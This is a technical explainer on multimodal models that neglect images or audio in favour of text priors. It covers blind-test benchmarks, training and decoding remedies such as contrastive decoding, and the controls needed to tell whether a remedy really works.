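The network without cameras stayed as close to the human path as the others did, partly because 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead. Blanking VAD's images destroyed its ability to detect objects but added only 9 cm to its distance from the human path. But without images, planned paths hit the road edge 50% more often, which the usual distance measure does not capture.

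Li and colleagues also gave VAD false speeds. Halving the speed raised the average distance to 3.19 metres, but this is weak evidence of a fault, since a car really moving at half the speed should plan a shorter path. A false speed of 100 m/s gave stronger evidence. After three seconds, the planned position was 306 metres from the human's, about as far as a car would travel in that time at that speed.

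*NAVSIM* (2024) replaced this evaluation with a short simulation. The model plans four seconds of driving from real sensor data, and the score is

score = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the road, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe margin and C for comfort. A collision with another road user that is the car's fault makes the whole score zero. The designers also dropped scenes in which continuing at the same speed and in the same direction scored above 80%. This cut that strategy's average from 79% to 22%, while human drivers scored 95% on the remaining scenes. Filtering with one simple strategy was bound to lower that strategy's score, however, and it leaves other shortcuts in place.

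Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found a modality shortcut in *Driving on Memory*. They replaced a model's camera input with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot, then trained the planning part of the model to use them. The stored features can show the road layout and where traffic tends to be heavy, but not the current cars, pedestrians or lights.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories | Car's motion only |
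|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, safety tests | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIM, the model hardly needed to detect current traffic because it drove cautiously and the car's initial motion often showed that braking had begun. Bench2Drive removes that clue by starting each route from a standstill. Its runs are also much longer, and each action affects what happens next. RealEngine has only 21 safety tests, but they insert extra vehicles that could not be in any memory.

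Memories are a fairer replacement than blank images because they preserve the road and remove only the traffic. As with the text-only model that answered chest X-ray questions, the result shows what the benchmark allows but doesn't show how a camera-based model behaves. To test a particular model, an evaluator can keep the car's speed the same, put a stationary vehicle in its path and check whether the plan changes.

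### Driving advice that fits almost any video

Some driving models produce text instead of a path. In *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction*, Sakajo, Takato and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL about ten seconds of video from two cameras, one facing the road and one facing the driver, and asked what was happening and what the car should do. Before further training, the models gave mostly generic guidance. In one clip, a driver rolled through an intersection on an icy road without stopping. The 7-billion-parameter model gave ten tips for driving in snow, including keeping a full tank of fuel, but did not mention the failure to stop. It had used the video enough to recognise the snow, but its advice would have suited almost any winter drive.

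Training on 1,719 clips raised the BLEU score of the model's advice, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 1.15 to 13.40. The gain could come from learning how the reference answers are usually phrased rather than from using the video better, because every clip came with the same two questions. On the icy-road clip, the trained 3-billion-parameter model described the road as dry. Pairing each question with the video of a different incident would be a better test, because good advice should then change.

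### Answering questions about sound from text

The audio equivalent of a blind test is a deaf test, in which the model gets the question and options without the recording. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) ran this test with language models on MMAU, a benchmark about speech, music and other sounds. Gemma-3-27B scored 48.3%, which is 22.6 points above chance. With the earlier correction for guessing, that is equivalent to answering about 30% of the questions correctly without guessing. Gemma also outscored two audio models that had the recordings, LTU-AS and SALMONN, on every benchmark in the study.

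*MMAU-Pro* (2025) tries to prevent this by adding answer options and making the wrong ones more plausible. Language models given no audio score 16 to 30% on it, compared with the high 20s to low 40s on earlier benchmarks. The extra options account for some of that drop, so a fair comparison needs to correct for chance.

The choice of language model also matters. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) pairs each of eight audio models with the language model it is built on, such as Voxtral-Mini-3B with Ministral-3B, which gives a closer comparison than an unrelated language model would. An evaluator should still run the audio model itself without the recording, since it may have learned during audio training which answers are common.

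Silence, like a black image, is itself evidence, for example that no dog is barking. A recording from another question is a fairer replacement for the original audio.

### Inferring sounds from the picture

A model can also guess the sound in a video from the picture. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) mutes an instrument that is visibly playing, such as a cello, and asks models whether its sound is present. None of the models tested gave the expected results, and open models did especially badly. A model that always answers "no" would be right on every muted video, so the test needs the original videos too.

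*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) tests models by shifting a video's soundtrack in time, removing it or replacing it with another. Each change tests something different, since a model might detect that a bark is missing but not that it comes two seconds late. When the researchers kept the video the same and changed the soundtrack, current models produced nearly identical captions.

Audio-visual models may receive sound but fail to use it. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found information about the sounds in the models' middle layers, even though the models' descriptions matched the picture when sound and picture conflicted. When asked to describe only the audio, Qwen2.5-Omni began describing a man and a table.

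Models can also make the reverse error, so *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tests both directions, with 2,290 questions about whether a visible object can be heard and 1,136 about whether an audible object can be seen. It concludes that the shortcut occurs in the tasks that require listening. Before drawing that conclusion about another model, an evaluator should play it the original soundtrack without the picture to check that it can recognise a cello by sound alone.

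## Making a model use the neglected input

If tests show that a model neglects its images, a developer can change the training data, the training objective, the method for choosing output words, or the prompt. Changing the data addresses the cause most directly, because training barely strengthens the image pathway when the text already gives the answer.

### Changing the training data

Balanced pairs, like those in VQA v2, make it hard to guess the answer from the question alone. In the earlier example, where 95% of the bananas were yellow, training would strengthen the link from the colour detector to "yellow" about five times as fast if a green banana were added for every yellow one. The drawback is that balanced data doesn't teach the model to guess "yellow" when a picture is too dark to read, even though that is still the best answer in most kitchens.

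If no suitable second picture exists, a developer can make one by editing the first. This is slow and can create a new shortcut. If every edited picture has an unusual answer, the model may learn to avoid the usual answer whenever a picture looks generated. Running some ordinary pictures through the same generator removes that clue, as it does in testing.

A developer can also delete training questions that a text-only model answers correctly, as benchmark designers do with test questions, but this discards data that may help the model learn other skills. Deleting only the redundant text keeps the question in the training set. Yao and colleagues' geometry experiments showed that complete text widens the gap between text and vision, and they also tried combining complete and reduced text. The table shows their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the geometry dataset it trained on and on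 MathVerse, which it did not train on. The second row comes from a different run than the one reported earlier.

| Training | Complete text | Reduced text | MathVerse, more in text | MathVerse, more in diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 45.8% |
| Complete text | 73.1% | 52.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Both, mixed | 70.1% | 65.7% | 54.9% | 48.3% |
| Complete, then reduced | 70.6% | 66.3% | 57.0% | 50.6% |
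| Complete with matching, then reduced | 73.4% | 67.9% | 53.8% | 48.6% |

In the last row, the model first solves a problem with the complete text. If the solution is correct, training pushes the model to give the same next-word probabilities when it has only the reduced text. This method worked best on the training dataset, but the simpler two-stage training did better on MathVerse. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because their training figures label everything, while MathVerse's often don't. Training on complete text alone left the model worse at MathVerse than it was before training.

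Wu and colleagues, who tested whether models notice conflicts between image and text, argue that models also need training examples that contain several modalities at once, because of how attention works. Suppose a head gives every text token a raw score of 3 and every image token a raw score of 1. In an example with only text or only images, all the tokens get equal weight, so the difference in scores has no effect. When the two appear together, each text token gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an image token.

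Their remedy joins existing instructions from different modalities into one training example, so it needs no new data. They report that this reduced the imbalance in attention and improved results on several vision-language benchmarks. In a separate test without training, they added a constant to the attention scores of the neglected input, and the model detected up to 18 percentage points more of the conflicts between image and text. This supports a causal role for attention, at least in detecting conflicts.

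### Changing the objective

Some remedies keep the data and change the training objective. An early example, *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), adds a branch that receives only the question to a visual question-answering model during training. The branch multiplies each answer's score by a number between 0 and 1, and training computes the error from the adjusted scores.

Suppose the main model gives "yellow" and "green" a score of 2 each, and the branch multiplies them by 0.9 and 0.1. The scores become 1.8 and 0.2, which gives "yellow" a probability of 83%. The loss on a yellow banana is then −ln 0.83 = 0.18, compared with 0.69 without the branch, while the loss on a green banana is 1.78. The main model therefore learns mostly from the bananas whose color the branch predicts incorrectly from the question alone. After training, the developer discards the branch.

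The branch takes little compute to run, but the developer has to know in advance that the shortcut comes from the question. Training also puts less pressure on the main model to learn that most bananas are yellow, because the branch supplies that information during training and is then removed.

Gradient balancing, another early approach, speeds up learning from the neglected input or slows it down for the dominant one. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, the text pathway starts growing at a rate of 0.9 and the image pathway at 0.5. Multiplying the image's learning rate by four raises its growth rate to 2, so the network learns the image first and the text then adds nothing. Speeding up learning from the neglected input also fixed the network that had relied on the colour of handwritten digits. The method suits networks with a separate branch for each input but is harder to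 apply to VLMs, which process image and text tokens in the same layers. If the neglected input is uninformative, speeding up learning from it may only help the network memorise noise.

#### Penalising movement towards the text-only answer

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues turned LPB, their measure of how far an answer depends on the text, into part of the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × LPB,

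where λ sets the weight of the new term. They used λ = 10 and trained eight VLMs on 6,000 yes/no questions from VQA v2. To calculate LPB, they ran each training example four times, with both inputs, only the text, only the image, and neither. That is the main cost of the method.

They then tested the models on VLind-Bench's final question, which asks about pictures that contradict common sense. Training without the LPB term raised average accuracy by only 1.4 points, and accuracy was another 4.5 points higher with it. Seven of the eight models improved when the term was added, by 2.2 to 7.9 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 0.4. The smallest gain, for Molmo2-8B, could be chance, because it varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The average gain rose from 0.9 points at the lowest value of λ to 5.3 at the highest, which is good evidence that the LPB term caused it.

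The gain is harder to interpret. The LPB term rewards a model for moving away from its text-only answer, which on VLind-Bench is almost the same as moving towards the correct one. The ordinary loss should discourage a model from reversing all its answers, since it penalises wrong answers to ordinary questions. But the researchers report the trained models' accuracy only on VLind-Bench, so it is unknown whether the models got worse at questions where common sense is right.

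#### Reconstructing hidden parts of the image

The reconstruction loss that Li, Zhang and colleagues added trains a model to predict image tokens hidden from it. The target comes from a second copy of the model, the teacher, which receives the whole image. After each step, the teacher's weights become

new teacher = d × old teacher + (1 − d) × current model,

where d is between 0 and 1. With d close to 1, the teacher changes slowly and provides a stable target.

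The loss can fall even when visual detail is lost, because the hidden image tokens are trivial to predict if the model and teacher both give all image tokens the same output. Li, Zhang and colleagues observed the model moving towards this solution, with image tokens becoming more alike than they were without the new loss. They therefore added a second term that compares every pair of tokens and penalises the model when its pattern of similarities differs from the teacher's. They also modified this term because matching the teacher did little by itself to make the tokens more distinct.

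The method requires extra runs of both the model and the teacher. It preserves more visual information, but the loss does not train the model to use that information when the model favors the usual answer. The method is therefore better suited to models that fail to perceive visual details than to models that perceive them but do not use them.

#### Learning from a closer view

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has an advantage. In *OPD-V* (Aniri, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the advantage is a better view. The model answers a question about the original image. One copy then scores the same words after receiving an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and another scores them after receiving that crop with a random rectangle blacked out. The margin for each word is

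δ = log P(word | enlarged crop) − log P(word | partly blacked-out crop).

If "green" has a probability of 0.6 with the enlarged crop and 0.2 with the blacked-out one, the margin δ is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A word such as "is" may have the same probability in both cases, so its margin is zero. Training uses only words with a positive margin, gives more weight to larger margins, and moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy given the enlarged crop.

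Across six tests on high-resolution images, Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy rose from 64.3% to 80.0%. An earlier method, Vision-OPD, which also trains with a crop around the evidence, reached 77.1% with the same model and data, so most of the gain doesn't require comparing two views. Each training step took 240 seconds, compared with 352 for standard self-distillation, partly because the model's answers were shorter. But the method needs training data that identifies the relevant region.

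Aniri and colleagues describe the problem as text dominating the model's reasoning. Their six tests mainly require finding small details in large images, and none is designed to make the usual answer wrong. The results therefore show that the model perceives detail better, but not whether it would count correctly if shown a dog with five legs.

#### Rewarding dependence on the image

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Yao and colleagues encouraged image use indirectly, by removing text. A developer could instead reward it directly, with a bonus such as

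bonus = log P(answer | image, question) − log P(answer | question).

A model could increase this bonus without using the image any better. Suppose it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 with the image and 0.90 without it, for a bonus of 0.05. If training lowers the second probability to 0.10, the bonus rises to 2.25, although the model has only become worse at predicting the usual colour of bananas without the image. Calculating the second probability with a fixed copy of the model prevents this. Another option is to reward the model only when it answers correctly for both pictures in a balanced pair. Without the images, it could do this only by luck.

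### Changing how the model chooses its words

Contrastive decoding needs no training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run a model twice for each word, once with the image and once with a noisy version of it. If z is the model's score for a possible next word, the adjusted score is

z_adjusted = (1 + α) z_image − α z_distorted,

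where α sets the strength. The idea is that the noisy image leaves the model with little except its prior, so subtracting the second score removes the prior's influence.

Suppose the banana is green, but the model slightly prefers "yellow":

| Word | Score with image | Score with distorted image | Adjusted score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 |
| Green | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 |

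"Green" now has the higher score, because the clear image raised its score and left the score for "yellow" unchanged. The same rule can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a yellow banana has a slight green tint, and the model gives "yellow" 2.0 and "green" 1.0 with the clear image, but 2.0 and −0.5 with the distorted one. The adjusted scores are 2.0 and 2.5, so the model answers "green".

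To keep the subtraction from promoting absurd words, the method first drops any word whose probability with the clear image is below a set fraction, often 10%, of the most likely word's probability. "Green" passes this check in both examples, so the check would not prevent the mistake.

#### Gains from answering "yes" more often

The original paper tested the method on POPE's yes/no questions about objects in photographs. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the improvements had little to do with the images. They compared contrastive decoding with two tricks that only make a model answer "yes" more often. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions.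 The harder questions ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

| Method | Accuracy, random objects | "Yes" answers | Accuracy, harder questions | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 83.6% | 42.6% |
| Contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| "Yes" prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 83.7% | 44.0% |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.6% | 50.1% |

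On the first set, the model originally said "yes" too rarely, so almost anything that made it say "yes" more often could raise accuracy. On a different set, where it already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, contrastive decoding raised that rate to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

The distorted image, like the black images in the blind tests, makes the model tend to answer "no". Subtracting the scores the model gives with that image therefore pushes the answer towards "yes", whatever the clear picture shows.

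The original paper's figures also show signs of a shift towards "yes" answers in LLaVA-1.5. On one set of harder questions, its accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.1%. It correctly said "yes" for more of the objects that were present (88.8%, up from 79.2%), but a smaller share of its "yes" answers were right (70.8%, down from 73.2%). Since half the objects were present, its rate of "yes" answers must have risen from about 54% to 63%. Such a shift can't explain InstructBLIP's gain, because its accuracy rose from 70.6% to 75.1% while its rate of "yes" answers fell slightly.

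The gain from contrastive decoding may come from its rule that drops unlikely words. Many tests of the method sample words according to their probabilities. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so it wrongly answers "yes" about one time in eleven. If the rule drops any word less than 10% as likely as the top word, the cutoff is 9.1%, and the model always answers "no". Always taking the most likely word would have the same effect. When the researchers dropped unlikely words without doing the subtraction, they got much of the gain, though contrastive decoding still did better in some cases.

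Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured the shift for each question. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual contrastive decoding moved 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". The average shift was 3.32 for wrong "yes" answers and 3.60 for right ones, so the method hardly distinguished between them. Adding one constant to the "yes" score of all 9,000 questions raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested. The constant contains no information about any picture, though they chose the best one after trying several, which favours it slightly.

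In a captioning test, the same model named an absent object in 57.2% of its captions when it used contrastive decoding, and in 50.0% when it chose the most likely word each time. With random noise in place of the contrastive adjustment, the figure was 51.4%.

This is strong evidence that the method doesn't stop models from inventing objects, at least in the models tested (7 to 13 billion parameters). It doesn't settle whether the method helps with colours or counts, where the prior favours a particular wrong answer rather than "yes" or "no". Testing the method on both purple and yellow bananas would answer that more directly.

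### Changing the prompt

Telling a model to rely on the picture is the simplest remedy, but such warnings raised accuracy on counterfactual images by only a few points. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues instead searched for a separate instruction for each question. GPT-5.4-mini proposed short instructions to put before the question, and the search kept the one with the lowest LPB. GPT-5.4-mini received only earlier instructions and their scores, so it could not leak the answer.

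They tried this on 374 VLind-Bench questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered incorrectly. The search corrected 113 of them (30.2%), while the fixed instruction "Please answer the following:" corrected seven (1.9%). Successful instructions were often general, such as "State only the details you can directly see in the image:". Of the 113 corrections, 73 changed "true" to "false" and 40 changed "false" to "true", so the instructions did not simply favour one answer.

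The comparison favors the search in two ways. The search could choose among dozens of instructions, while the control had only one, which didn't mention the image. A fairer control would use a fixed instruction to look at the picture, or run the same search with shuffled scores. The search also covered only two-option questions the model had answered wrong, so any change of answer counted as a correction. Qwen3-VL-8B had answered about 470 other questions correctly. If the search changed more than 113 of those answers (about 24%), overall accuracy would fall.

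The search also takes a lot of compute for everyday use. Each question needs up to 38 evaluations, each with two runs of the VLM, plus six calls to the model that proposes instructions.

### Making a model report a missing image

None of these remedies helps when an upload fails and the model describes an image it never received. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose nonexistent images of five kinds, 200 times each. Across the five kinds, the model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

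OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when important content was missing, but the problem partly returned in later versions, so training alone is not a dependable safeguard. In such training, developers should include each question both with and without its image. Otherwise, a model could earn the reward by refusing every question of that type. Evaluators should likewise measure how often the model notices a missing image and how often it wrongly says one is missing.

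A simple software check is more reliable for the most basic failure, when the model receives no usable image. Before a request reaches the model, the program can confirm that it contains an image file that opens and isn't blank. Strict output formats should also allow an answer such as "image missing". Neither measure detects a valid image of the wrong patient.

Asadi and colleagues propose another possible check, comparing a model's responses with and without the image. This requires running the model twice, and it can't establish whether the model used the image in any single case, since the two responses may match even if it did.

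### How a remedy can fool its evaluator

Many remedies from around 2019 looked successful on VQA-CP, whose test questions roughly reverse the answer patterns of its training questions. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most of these methods exploited how the test was made, since a method could do well just by avoiding the common training answers.

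Suppose "yes" is correct for 80% of one type of yes/no question in training and 20% in the test. Guessing at random with the training frequencies scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Guessing with the frequencies reversed scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, without using the images. Teney and colleagues built such baselines, including one that takes an ordinary model and discards its highest-scoring answer. On some types of question, these baselines beat the best published methods.

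Two common practices hid the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test questions. They also checked performance on ordinary questions only after retraining the model on VQA v2. VQA v2's balanced pairs make "yes" and "no" about equally common, so a method that reverses the training pattern has little to reverse and barely lowers accuracy.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested HINT and SCR, two remedies that seemed closer to real grounding. Both train a model to respond more strongly to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. The researchers repeated the training with hints that pointed to irrelevant or random parts.

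| Hints | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On VQA-CP, meaningless hints helped as much as relevant ones. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training removed the models' learned bias towards common answers, which helps when those answers are wrong and hurts when they are right. A model trained without hints, but with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the examples, reached 48.9% accuracy.

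The relevant hints improved grounding somewhat, raising the share of correct answers for which the most influential region was among the three most relevant. But that share was still only 29.8% for HINT and 19.8% for SCR, and the improvement did not show up in accuracy on VQA-CP.

### Controls for judging a remedy

The random-hint experiment suggests a control for any remedy, which is to replace the method's useful signal with a meaningless one and keep everything else the same. If the gain remains, the signal didn't cause it.

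| Remedy | Meaningless version |
|---|---|
| LPB as part of the loss | Use the text-only answer to another question |
| Reconstruction | Predict the hidden tokens of another image |
| Learning from a closer view | Enlarge a random part of the picture |
| Contrastive decoding | Add a constant to "yes", or random noise of the same size |
| Prompt search guided by LPB | Shuffle the LPB scores |

The evaluator also needs to test the method on a different kind of shift from the one used to develop it. A method tuned on VQA-CP's reversed answers could be tested on recoloured objects or on captions that contradict the picture. Another useful test makes the usual answer less common without making it rare. A method that just avoids common answers will do badly on that test, while a model that uses the picture should do well on all of them. The method's settings have to stay fixed between tests, or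 it could be tuned to the second test too.

The third control is accuracy on examples where the prior gives the right answer. It must be measured on the same trained model, since a copy retrained on other data may behave differently. Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many correct answers a remedy makes wrong and how many wrong answers it corrects. For yes/no questions, the rate of "yes" answers should be reported alongside accuracy.

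Even a small loss on ordinary pictures can outweigh a large gain on unusual ones. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy on unusual pictures from 60% to 80% but lowers it on ordinary ones from 95% to 92%. If s is the share of unusual pictures, the change in overall accuracy is

20s − 3(1− s) points,

which is positive only when s is above 3/23, or about 13%. If one picture in 100 is unusual, the remedy costs almost 3 points overall. It could still be worthwhile in a job like the wheel inspection described earlier.
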